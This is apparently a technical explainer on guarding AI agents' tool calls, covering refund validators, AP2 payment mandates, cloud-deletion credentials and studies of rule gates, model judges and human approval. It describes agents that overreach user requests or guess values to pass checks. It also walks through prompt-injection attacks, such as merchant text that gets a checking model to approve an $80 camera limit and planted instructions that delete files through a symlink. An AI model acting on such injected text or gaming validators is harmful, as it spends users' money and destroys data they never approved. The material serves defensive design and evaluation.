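An agent can often correct a mistake if the error message is specific. Quarkiverse recommends messages that name the field, the value received and the expected format. By contrast, the log of a refused call in Classmethod's test gives the reason as "no determining policies", meaning no rule permitted the call. A model that received only this text couldn't tell whether the amount, the user or the tool was the problem.

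A more detailed error message isn't always better. Suppose the validator returns "Refund refused: the limit is 15000." A model helping a customer might then request 15000, or two refunds of 7500, though neither amount is based on what the customer paid. The message gives the model a way to pass the check without finding the correct amount.

Messages should therefore depend on what went wrong:

| Reason for refusal | What the model should receive | Who acts next |
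|---|---|---|
| The amount is text, not a whole number | The field, the value and the expected format | The model |
| A required value is missing | A question for the user | The user |
| The order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else | "Not found", without a list of valid numbers | The user |
| The amount doesn't match the item | An instruction to read the order again and ask which item the customer means | The model, then the user |
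| The amount is over a limit | Notice that a member of staff will review the request | A member of staff |
| The validator couldn't complete the check | Notice of a temporary fault, with an instruction to leave the request unchanged | The software |

Quarkiverse's toolkit has two kinds of refusal. `failure` returns a message to the model, which can try again, while `fatal` stops the run. The documentation reserves `fatal` for serious problems and gives authorization failures as an example, but its sample check for administrator rights returns `failure`. For refunds and deletions, stopping is the better response to an authorization failure, because a model that isn't allowed to delete a volume shouldn't keep trying different arguments.

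Retries also need a limit, because each attempt gives a wrong value another chance to pass. A made-up IBAN in the right format has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing the check-digit test. If the model tries ten such numbers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (96/97)<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. After 67 tries, it is about 50%.

The software should count attempts for the whole task, not for each exact request, since a model that guesses sends a different request every time. In the kettle example, that means counting every refused refund in the conversation, whatever its order number or amount. Two or three attempts are probably enough for format errors, but a second refusal for a payee, an order or a volume should go to a person.

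AgentCore's session history could help with this, because it records each refused call as an error event that later rules can count. But it records the tools' own errors the same way, so a few connection failures might use up the allowance. A new session would reset the count here too.

A stricter rule accepts a changed value only if new information explains the change. If the validator rejects `ord_1074` and the model then submits `ord_1047`, the software can check whether a lookup or customer message has supplied that number since the rejection. If not, the new value is probably a guess, and the agent should ask the customer for the order number.

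## Can the provider check what the user approved?

The shop's payment processor never receives the customer's message about the kettle. Similarly, when a customer's own agent buys something, the bank and the seller don't see the customer's instructions. If the customer asks for an espresso machine under €100 and the agent orders one for €900, neither has a reason to refuse.

A *mandate* is a signed record of what the user approved. The agent presents it with the purchase so that other companies can compare the two. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

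Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which works this way, in 2025. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), version 0.1 dealt mainly with purchases that the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases that the agent makes while the user is away.

### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles, and one company may play several of them. Most of the examples below come from AP2's *Implementation Considerations*.

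| Role | What it does | Who might play it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, fills the basket and presents the mandates | A shopping assistant |
| Merchant | Signs the basket and its price, and checks that the agent may buy these items | An online shop |
| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment details and releases them for an approved payment | A digital wallet |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment details were released for this basket, and takes the payment | The shop's payment company |
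| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent | A wallet app, a browser or a fixed screen in the assistant's app |

The *checkout mandate* records what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* records what the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, where there is one, the card network. Because of this split, the credential provider doesn't need the shopping list and the merchant doesn't need the user's spending limits.

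When the user is present, a purchase takes six steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the items and the total.
2. The agent picks a card from the credential provider and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the drafts. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface has them signed.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
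5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current basket and asks its processor to take the payment.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the merchant each return a signed receipt.

The mandates in these steps are *closed*: each covers one exact purchase. A user who wants to let the agent buy without asking again signs *open* mandates instead, which set limits on details such as items, merchants, amounts and dates. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it writes closed mandates for it and signs them with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so another program can't use a stolen copy. The companies that check the purchase receive both kinds and test each closed mandate against the limits in the open one.

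Either the user's wallet or the company that makes the agent can sign to show the user's approval. In the first case, a bank or another issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the wallet signs with it. In the second, the company signs after obtaining the user's consent, and the merchant has to trust that the company obtained it. AP2 forbids the company from letting its agent access the signing key.

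### How a hash ties the payment to the basket

The two mandates go to different companies, so AP2 links them with a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that can be used to detect changes to a request after a manager approves it. The agent's software computes the hash of the merchant's signed checkout and puts it in both closed mandates.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a standard for how agents and shops exchange baskets and orders. In an example from its *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the merchant signs a checkout for two widgets at $25 each plus $4 tax, for a total of $54. If somebody changes the total to $56, the hash of the new checkout no longer matches either mandate. For the same reason, an attacker who steals the payment mandate can't spend it on another basket.

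A matching hash shows that the text is unchanged, but the basket might have changed since the merchant signed it, so UCP also requires the merchant to compare the approved ID, items and totals with the current session before completing the order.

### Three rules that keep models out of the decision

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and treats every model as a potential attacker. Three of the protocol's rules matter most for keeping a manipulated model from approving its own purchase.

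*Validation must run in deterministic code*, which always gives the same answer for the same input. A merchant may use a model to talk to customers' agents, but ordinary code has to compare the price with the limit. If a model made the comparison, a product description claiming that limits don't apply during a sale could lead it to accept a payment over the limit.

*The trusted surface must run on fixed code, not a language model.* If a model composed the approval screen, injected text could make the screen show $50 while the user signed for $80. The shopping agent may still draft the mandate that the fixed code displays.

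*A limit that the checking software doesn't recognise counts as failed.* AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit, so a shop with older software will sometimes receive one it can't evaluate. If the software skipped it, the user would lose the protection of a limit they had signed and have no way to find out. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that the merchant or credential provider can instead use the `unresolved_constraint` error to bring the user back to approve the exact purchase.

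### One purchase while the user is away

AP2's published samples include an order for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers and a payment limit of $200. Suppose a user wants those sneakers for a wedding on 9 May and asks an agent to buy them when the price falls. She signs an open checkout mandate for one pair in women's size 9 from Demo Merchant, and an open payment mandate with limits like these:

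```json
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "USD", "min": 0, "max": 20000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [{ "id": "merchant_1", "name": "Demo Merchant" }] },
  { "type": "payment.execution_date",
    "not_after": "2026-04-30T23:59:59Z" },
  { "type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxbbt..." }
]
```

The amounts are in cents. The last entry is the hash of her open checkout mandate, so the agent can't spend the $200 on anything but the sneakers. The full mandate also contains the agent's public key and can have an expiry time, which AP2 recommends keeping as short as the task allows.

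| What the agent finds | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at $199, delivered on 4 May | Passes | Passes | The shoes arrive in time |
| One pair at $214, delivered on 4 May | Passes | Fails, because 21400 is more than 20000 | The credential provider releases no payment token |
| One pair at $199, delivered on 20 May | Passes | Passes | The user pays for shoes that arrive after the wedding |

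In the second case, the agent can still ask the user to approve the $214 purchase directly. In the third, every company did its job, but the signed date limits when the agent may pay, not when the shoes must arrive. The user mentioned the wedding only in the conversation.

### Approval and intent

As the third purchase shows, a valid mandate proves that somebody approved certain limits through a channel the merchant trusts, but not that those limits matched what the user wanted.

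AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" among its principles, but a mandate cannot fully deliver this. The shopping agent still infers what the user wants and drafts the limits from it, and AP2 does not specify how. The agent must repeat the task back to the user before she leaves, and a merchant can bring her back if the request is too vague, but neither helps if she overlooks a missing delivery date.

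Adding more limits would help up to a point. Somebody could define a delivery limit, but every shop that didn't support it would have to refuse the purchase. And a user who has to read fifteen limits before buying shoes will probably stop reading them.

Proof of approval is still useful. If each party follows the rules, the most the user can lose in this example is $199, spent on one pair of the right shoes from a shop she named. Without the mandate, a manipulated agent could spend whatever the card allows. The mandates and receipts also record what the user approved and what the merchant accepted, which would help in a dispute, although AP2 doesn't specify who should win.

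AP2's two mandates cover purchases, so they wouldn't help with the kettle refund, where the shop's agent is the one sending money.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

In an August 2026 analysis of version 0.2, Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats and built working attacks for the eight they rated high risk. Their main conclusion was that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs.

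In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The agent consists of several models, and one of them compares each draft mandate with the user's request. A software update has loosened its instructions, so it now accepts differences that the surrounding text seems to justify. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation "headroom", and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
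2. The merchant's price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
3. The agent's software copies the range into the mandate, with a maximum of 8000 cents, and adds no limit on the payee.
4. The checking model raises no objection. The trusted surface presents the $80 and the missing payee limit as headroom, and the user approves.
5. The merchant prices the same camera at $80, and every later check passes.

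This attack needs a badly configured agent, a dishonest merchant and a user who accepts the explanation on the screen, and ordinary checks can guard against it. Code should keep the user's original $50 limit and refuse any draft with a higher maximum. The screen should show the exact maximum and whether any payee is allowed. Aviv and colleagues also recommend never raising a limit because of a merchant's text.

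The ratings measure how severe an attack would be without countermeasures, not how often it happens. Each score is the average of a general severity score and one for features specific to agents, reduced slightly because nobody has observed the attacks in real deployments. Manipulating what the agent reads scored 7.2 out of 10, just above the 7.0 threshold for high risk. One person assigned the original scores. Eight other raters each scored a selection of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original.

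The team also wrote a scanner that looks for these weaknesses in a company's AP2 software. With all its methods switched on, the scanner found 14 of 18 planted weaknesses across four test set-ups. In the set-up with several cooperating models, the weaknesses it missed included manipulated reading material.

An earlier red-team study of version 0.1, published by Debi, Zhu and Gupta in January 2026, similarly found that misleading input can shape a purchase that is then correctly signed.

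### Using an approval twice

A shopping agent may also present a valid mandate more than once, perhaps because a connection dropped and its software tried again. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied this problem in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), which predates version 0.2. They distinguished *replay*, which is reusing a mandate for the same purchase, from a failure of *context binding*, which is using it for a different task or merchant.

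Their solution is a program that sits between the agent and the merchant and adds two checks to the usual signature and expiry checks. It computes a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, and compares it with a hash inside the signed mandate. It also records each mandate's one-time number and refuses any mandate whose number it has already recorded. It looks up and records the number in a single step, as with the shop's refund budget.

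In simulations, the four versions of the verifier performed as follows:

| Checks | Same purchase again | Different task or merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Stopped none | Stopped none |
| Plus the context hash | Stopped none | Stopped all |
| Plus the one-time number | Stopped all | Stopped none |
| Plus both | Stopped all | Stopped all |

The full verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. Most of that time went to the signature check any verifier would need, and the two additions took roughly 1.2 milliseconds. Lan and colleagues reported no false blocks.

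The 0% and 100% figures follow almost directly from the design, since a verifier that doesn't record used mandates can't detect when one is reused. They show that both checks are needed to stop these attacks, but not that the verifier would stop every attack on a live system. The speed measurement is more informative, but it comes from a simulated workload with a mock merchant.

Refusing every repeat could also cause trouble when the first attempt fails. The verifier marks the number as used before the merchant acts, so if the merchant's system then crashes, a legitimate retry looks like a replay. The agent would need a way to find out whether the purchase went through, as with an idempotency key. The researchers also acknowledge that none of this stops a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate once for the wrong purchase.

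### Which faults have been fixed?

Version 0.2 fixed much of the problem that Lan and colleagues described. It ties a closed payment mandate to one checkout and an open one to a particular agent's key. The remaining faults are in the specification, in sample code and in how companies might build their own systems.

| Fault | Where it lies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a mandate for a different purchase | Specification, version 0.1 | Addressed in version 0.2 |
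| An agent uses one open mandate for several purchases | Specification | Partly fixed, because payment companies may refuse repeats but don't have to |
| Examples break the protocol's own rule on amounts | Specification | Still in the version 0.2 text |
| Pages disagree about permitted signature types | Specification | Still in the version 0.2 text |
| The agent can write its own fraud signals | Sample code | Present in the code Aviv and colleagues examined |
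| An agent accepts a lookalike address for the protocol | A company's own code | Requires an exact comparison |
| Misleading text shapes the mandate before signing | Outside what signatures protect | Limits reduce the damage, but don't prevent it |

The second row deserves the most attention. Suppose the agent signs two closed mandates for $199 sneakers at the same moment, both under the $200 open mandate. Each is within the limit, but together they total $398. AP2 instructs the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the model, not to do this. That is probably a mistake, since the same page classes models as attackers. Elsewhere, AP2 suggests that deterministic code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. A payment company that wants reliable protection should refuse the second mandate itself.

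Users can allow repeat purchases within a total budget, and the company that checks the mandate then has to keep a running total. Spending could still exceed the budget if the mandate permits cards from two wallets, because each wallet might count only its own payments.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the amount range to be in whole cents, but its short example sets a maximum of `100.50`. The budget example uses `1000.00`, and the text doesn't specify whether that means dollars or cents. Developers who copy these examples could confuse dollars with cents and get amounts wrong by a factor of 100.

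AP2's pages disagree about signatures that always produce the same result for the same text. One page forbids them for the merchant's checkout because an outsider might guess the contents of a basket from its hash. Another allows them if the merchant adds a random value. Either rule may be safe, but if a merchant follows one, parties that follow the other could reject its checkouts.

The weak point in the sample code is `risk_data`, a set of signals that companies use to judge whether a payment is fraudulent. Under the specification, the trusted surface collects these signals, but in the code the shopping agent fills them in and nobody checks where they came from. A thief with a stolen card number could therefore run his own agent, report a low risk and claim that the cardholder had already passed an extra identity check. In Aviv and colleagues' demonstration, the processor then skips the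 identity check.

Even the repaired faults can return. Another of their attacks directs the agent to an address with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, where a server offers only version 0.1. If the agent's software doesn't compare the address exactly, the purchase loses the protections that version 0.2 added. Once both sides have agreed to use mandates, UCP forbids returning to an unprotected checkout, but this attack happens before they agree.

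### Simpler credentials with limits

A company can get part of the same protection from a payment credential that works only within limits. Stripe introduced one such credential, the *shared payment token*, in September 2025. The agent passes the seller a token that stands for the customer's saved card. Each token is limited to one seller, a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and Stripe refuses a charge outside those limits.

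Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both give the agent a token to use in place of the card number. At launch, the networks said the cardholder could also set conditions such as a spending limit.

Dakota, a payments company, lets customers limit an agent by payee and by the amount or number of payments in a period. If an agent may pay each of two suppliers $500 a week, adding a third supplier raises the most it can spend from $1,000 to $1,500 a week, although nobody has changed an approved amount. Dakota therefore allows a new payee only if the rule also has an overall ceiling.

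| Credential | What it limits | Who enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 closed mandates | One exact basket, payee, amount and payment method | Merchant, credential provider and processor, each for its own part |
| AP2 open mandates | Items, merchants, amounts, dates and repeat purchases, as the user chooses | The same companies |
| Stripe shared payment token | Seller, currency, maximum amount and expiry | Stripe |
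| Card networks' agent tokens | The agent's use of a card, plus conditions such as a spending limit | The card network, with the card's bank |
| Dakota's spending rules | Payees, and amount or number of payments per period | Dakota |

A Stripe token limited to Demo Merchant and a maximum of $200 would block the $214 purchase, as AP2 does. But the token doesn't list the items, so the agent could buy a $199 handbag. The seller has much less to build than with AP2, and one company enforces every limit. For a small purchase from a single shop, the token seems a better choice today than a full set of mandates. The case for mandates is stronger when the choice of item matters or when several companies need evidence of what the user approved.

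### How much of this is in use?

Shared payment tokens reached real customers quickly. OpenAI launched purchases from Etsy sellers in ChatGPT with them in September 2025.

AP2 is at an earlier stage. In mid-2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment or prototype. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol, so they built their own test system. Companies may be running private trials, but no public evidence shows how often mandates stop a wrong purchase or block a correct one.

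Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Core specification work will continue there, according to AP2's documentation. In the UCP version of 25 August 2026, mandates are still an optional extension. A merchant that adopts them now should expect the details to change.

### Could a mandate protect a storage volume?

No shared standard comparable to AP2 appears to be in use for cloud resources. AP2 allows others to define new types of mandate, so someone could write one for deletions, but a cloud host would have to agree to check it.

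The nearest everyday equivalent is a temporary credential for a single action. Suppose an engineer approves the deletion of one test volume. The company's software can then ask AWS for a credential with this policy attached:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:volume/vol-0123456789abcdef0"
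  }]
}
```

The credential can expire after 15 minutes. Until then, it allows the agent to delete only this volume, in this account and region. If injected text leads the model to name the customer database instead, AWS rejects the request.

This resembles a closed mandate, except that AWS receives no proof that the engineer approved the deletion. AWS can check that the company's software issued the permission, but the credential would look the same if the software had taken the volume ID from the model without asking anyone.

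The policy also identifies the volume but not its contents, so the credential would still work if the contents changed after approval. A true deletion mandate could include a hash of the volume's record, much as a payment mandate includes a hash of the basket, so that changing the record would cancel the approval.

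## How well do the checks work, and what do they miss?

A fair test of a validator needs three measures: the share of bad requests it stops, the share of correct requests it refuses (*false blocks*), and the share of tasks the agent still completes. Neither of the first two is enough alone, because a validator could stop every bad request by refusing all requests, or avoid false blocks by allowing all of them.

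### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose a shop's agent makes 10,000 refund requests, of which 50 are bad. The validator stops 95% of the bad requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. On average, this happens:

| | Bad requests | Correct requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 47.5 | 99.5 | 147 |
| Allowed | 2.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,853 |

Only about a third of the 147 refusals are right, even though the validator rarely errs, because correct requests outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1. Stopping every bad request would raise that share only from 32% to 33%, while cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise it to 83%.

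The validator may still be worth running. If each bad refund would lose €73.50, as in the kettle example, the validator prevents losses of about €3,490. Staff review of the 147 refusals costs €294, at €2 each.

The share of refusals that are correct also depends on how common bad requests are. In a test set where half the requests are bad, 99% of this validator's refusals would be correct. A vendor could honestly report that figure even though two in three refusals at the shop, where bad requests are rarer, would be mistakes.

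Task completion should be measured separately because one task can take many requests. With ten requests per task and a false-block rate of 1%, about 10% of tasks hit at least one false block. Some of them still succeed because the agent can ask the user or find another permitted way to finish the task.

### Results from four studies

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns written policies into fixed rules. A language model reads each clause of a policy and proposes rules, and ordinary code repairs or discards the ones that can't work. A gate then applies the remaining rules to every tool call. The gate takes facts only from the user's messages and from fields in real tool results, so a model's claim that the user approved a transfer has no effect. The paper tests this on two benchmarks, with Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) as the main agent. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline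 and a shop, each with a written policy. AgentDojo plants instructions in material such as bills and messages to test whether they redirect the agent.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a larger part in each decision. For every tool call, the model picks labels from a fixed list, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and rules allow or deny the call based on those labels. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules, a solver searched them for gaps, and people reviewed them. The tests covered four agent models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on outside material.

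In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) had a model write each policy as Python code, along with formal conditions the code must meet. Generated tests and a program verifier check the code before anyone uses it. While the agent runs, a model extracts the values the code needs. The main test covered four agent models on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which attacks agents through their instructions, the material they read and their memory.

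Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested enforcement outside the model with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leong first published the study in August, then released a corrected version in October, warning readers not to cite the August version for its headline results. One experiment had 3,750 attack trials and 750 benign ones, divided among five defence settings.

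In the table, a bad outcome on τ²-bench is a change to a booking or order that broke the policy. Elsewhere in the table, it is an attack that reached its goal. The ranges cover the four agent models.

| Study and test | Bad outcomes, without and with the check | Tasks completed, without and with the check | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, airline | 66.3%, 2.6% | 39.2%, 47.6% | Some cabin upgrades, but no overall rate |
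| Yu and colleagues, shop | 30.8%, 6.9% | 52.4%, 50.2% | No overall rate |
| Yu and colleagues, AgentDojo banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% | Two genuine payments in 48 runs |
| Yu and colleagues, AgentDojo Slack | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% | No separate count |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDojo | 3.1–6.9%, 0.0% | 65.3–87.8%, 61.2–75.5% | No separate count |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDyn | 3.6–11.1%, 0.4–0.7% | 46.7–76.7%, 43.3–66.7% | No separate count |
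| Miculicich and colleagues, ASB | 49.9–63.7%, 0.0% | 61.7–99.8% with no attack, 57.1–85.1% under attack with the check | No separate count |
| Leong, 4,500 trials | 18.5%, 0.0% | Not reported | Every benign privileged request from a user or tool source |

None of the four studies measured how often the checks wrongly block a company's ordinary traffic. The nearest figure comes from a second test by Miculicich and colleagues, in which an agent had to refuse web tasks that a particular user wasn't allowed to do. Between 5% and 9% of the refusals were wrong, depending on the model, while none were wrong on a similar test with hospital databases.

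### What a zero leaves out

More than half of the banking attacks failed even against the unprotected agent, so Yu and colleagues also counted attempts. With the gate on, the agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 122 of 288 runs, and the gate blocked it every time. This is better evidence that the gate works than the 0.0% alone.

Some injected payments still went out. In 8 of the 288 runs, the planted text asked for a transfer and the agent sent the money to somebody in the account's payment history. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, for a total of $41,250. The account holder hadn't asked for these payments, but the rule allows them because the payees are known, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks because the attacker didn't get the money.

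In the Slack test, the provenance rule blocked messages and invitations whose target the user hadn't named. This stopped attackers, but it also stopped most legitimate tasks, because the agent had to find the right person or channel by reading. In the banking test, the rule blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. A company that pays suppliers from invoices would have this problem every day unless it took account numbers from its supplier records.

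Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves, knowing something about the attackers' goals. The airline and shop policies came with the benchmark, so those results are more convincing. On the airline tasks, the agent completed more work with the gate than without it, although the difference was significant only when a task had to succeed in two, three or four repeated runs. One likely reason is that the gate blocks forbidden cancellations, which would leave the booking in the wrong final state and make the task count as failed. The agent also made far fewer changes with the gate, 116 instead of 353.

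The unprotected agent's 66.3% violation rate depends on how one reads the policy. Most of the gate's refusals on the airline tasks were for changes the customer hadn't confirmed. The researchers required a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rate falls to 36.8%.

Zhang and colleagues started from much lower attack rates, so their check had less to prevent. With the check, 0.4% to 0.7% of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded, or one or two in about 280. The more useful result is that the agent completed far fewer tasks when the rules had been developed on a different benchmark. With rules developed on AgentDojo, it completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60.0% for rules developed on AgentDyn itself. With rules developed on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 75.5% for AgentDojo's own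 rules. No attack succeeded in either case, but the agent failed too many tasks to be useful. A company should therefore expect to develop such rules on its own tasks.

Miculicich and colleagues compared several ways of responding to a policy violation on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ending the whole task stopped every attack but left no task completed. Telling the agent which policy it had broken and asking for a new plan kept task completion at 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because the agent could still go ahead. Combining the explanation with a hard block stopped all attacks and raised completion slightly, to 63.3%. This supports using refusals rather than warnings, if the refusal gives the agent enough information to continue.

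Leong's 0.0% needs the most careful reading because each request in that experiment already had a label for its source, and the software blocked unwanted sources before the model ran. A live system first has to work out the right label, which is often the hard part. The filter also blocked every benign request from a user or a tool for a high-risk action, so it would have blocked a user's request to delete her own files.

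### Follow the link before checking the path

A separate experiment by Leong tested a real permission check. The software held a token that allowed deletions only inside `/workspace/temp`. That folder contained a symbolic link, an entry that looks like an ordinary folder but leads elsewhere, in this case to the project's files. The experiment included planted instructions for the agent to delete files through the link.

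Two checks examined each of the agent's 34 attempts:

| Check | What it compares with the permitted folder | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | The path as written | Allowed all 34 |
| Link-resolving | The place the path leads to | Refused all 34 |

The software acted on the second check, so it did not delete the project's files. If it had acted on the first, it would have deleted something outside the permitted folder in 28 of 36 trials. A validator needs the same kind of lookup for a volume ID.

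Resolving the path checks whether the agent is allowed to act on a target, but not whether the user asked it to. When the planted text named a target inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials, using a valid token, though the user hadn't asked for the deletion. The analyses of AP2 found a similar gap in signed mandates.

Legitimate deletions went through in 120 of 150 trials. The failures came mainly from a limit on output length, which had cut off many of Claude's tool calls, rather than from the check. With a higher limit, 144 of 150 went through.

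### Fixed rules or a model as judge?

A *model-based judge* is a second language model that reads a proposed request, usually with the conversation, and decides whether to allow it. Researchers and vendors disagree about whether the judge should replace fixed rules, work alongside them or have no part in the decision.

Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time. Yu and colleagues' gate takes about three millionths of a second per decision. When they replaced it with a judge that read the whole conversation, task success didn't change significantly, but the average run took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. With a local model as the judge, reliability over repeated runs fell significantly. Rules can also remove a whole class of error. In Chethan's simulated factories, lists of real identifiers eliminated invented station numbers.

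Software enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. The shop's policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this clause into a proposed rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have moved past authentication. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the code that catches such defects, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't function.

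That code didn't catch subtler mistakes. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but lets a customer move to a better cabin on the same flights, and the gate refused both. The researchers' hand-written rules for measuring violations contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it.

Formal verification can miss errors too. VeriGuard's verifier can prove that code meets its conditions, but a model derives those conditions from English. If the code and the condition both contained the AWS sample's error, "less than $500" instead of "$500 or less", the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person still has to confirm that the conditions match what the user meant.

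A judge's main advantage is using context that nobody has put in a field. It can read the customer's complaint about a kettle and notice that the refund covers the whole parcel. It can also be too cautious. Miculicich and colleagues tested a judge on ASB, and both the judge and their generated code stopped every attack. But agents completed only 40% to 68% of their tasks with the judge, compared with 57% to 85% with the code.

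The best-known judge in daily use is part of Claude Code. In its *auto mode*, a model decides whether an action may run without the user's approval. Two tests gave very different results:

| Test | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figures | 17% | 0.4% |
| Independent stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The first row comes from Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic measured the misses on real cases where the agent did more than the user wanted, and the false blocks on real traffic. The second row comes from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of a test with 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up old branches or restarting a service. The scenarios differed in how clearly the user specified the task and how much damage an error could do. Another Claude model labelled the 253 resulting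 actions, and people checked the labels.

Both results can be right, because the stress test concentrated on ambiguous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the judge may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear. A company whose agent deletes cloud resources can probably expect a result between the two, depending on how precisely its engineers write their tickets.

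Judges also get plain facts wrong. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second opinion on 160 calls, and it disagreed with their rules on 77. In 30 of those, the records showed the judge was mistaken. For example, it rejected cabin changes because the customer might already have flown part of the trip, even though every flight was still in the future.

An attacker can also write text to mislead the checking model. In the camera attack on AP2, that model accepted a merchant's claim that a $50 purchase needed an $80 limit.

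The two methods work best on different questions. Code should decide anything it can compute, such as the refundable balance, the owner of an order or the environment a volume belongs to. A judge can then compare the request with the conversation. It should be able to refuse or refer a request, but not to overrule a refusal by the code. ActGov divides the work differently. Its rules depend on labels that a model chose, so a wrong label can cause it to allow a request it should not.

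In the shop's example, the rules miss 2.5 bad requests. If a judge with Anthropic's published rates checked everything the rules allowed, it would reduce the misses to about 0.4 and add about 39 false blocks. This assumes the judge is as good at catching bad requests that the rules miss as it is at catching others. It may be worse, because those are likely to be the hardest to catch.

### What does human approval add?

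A person can supply facts that no record contains. The customer knows whether she wanted a refund for the kettle or for everything, and an engineer may know that a colleague still needs a volume that looks unused. Approval helps only if the person reads and understands the request.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if only 50 in 10,000 were bad.

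A better test is to plant a bad request. In a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced a routine prompt with a dangerous command partway through each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Claude Code's auto mode caught it 89% of the time. Anthropic had a reason to want this result because it was making auto mode the default, but the decline over a session fits the approval fatigue it had described earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. According to Resilient Cyber, the company also described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

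Checking is also harder for people without a technical background, because they may not know what a tool does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 such people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on a model-based judge, and the third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

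The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than the judge. Participants could set each category to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

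With four rules per person, the 140 rules imply a group of 35 people and 245 overreaching actions. About 60% of those actions therefore went ahead. Based on the reported difference, people who approved each action still let roughly 40% through. None of them had their own money or files at stake, so they may have been more relaxed than they would be at home.

Poor prompts also contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because all the reports describe harm, they can't show how often approval prevented it.

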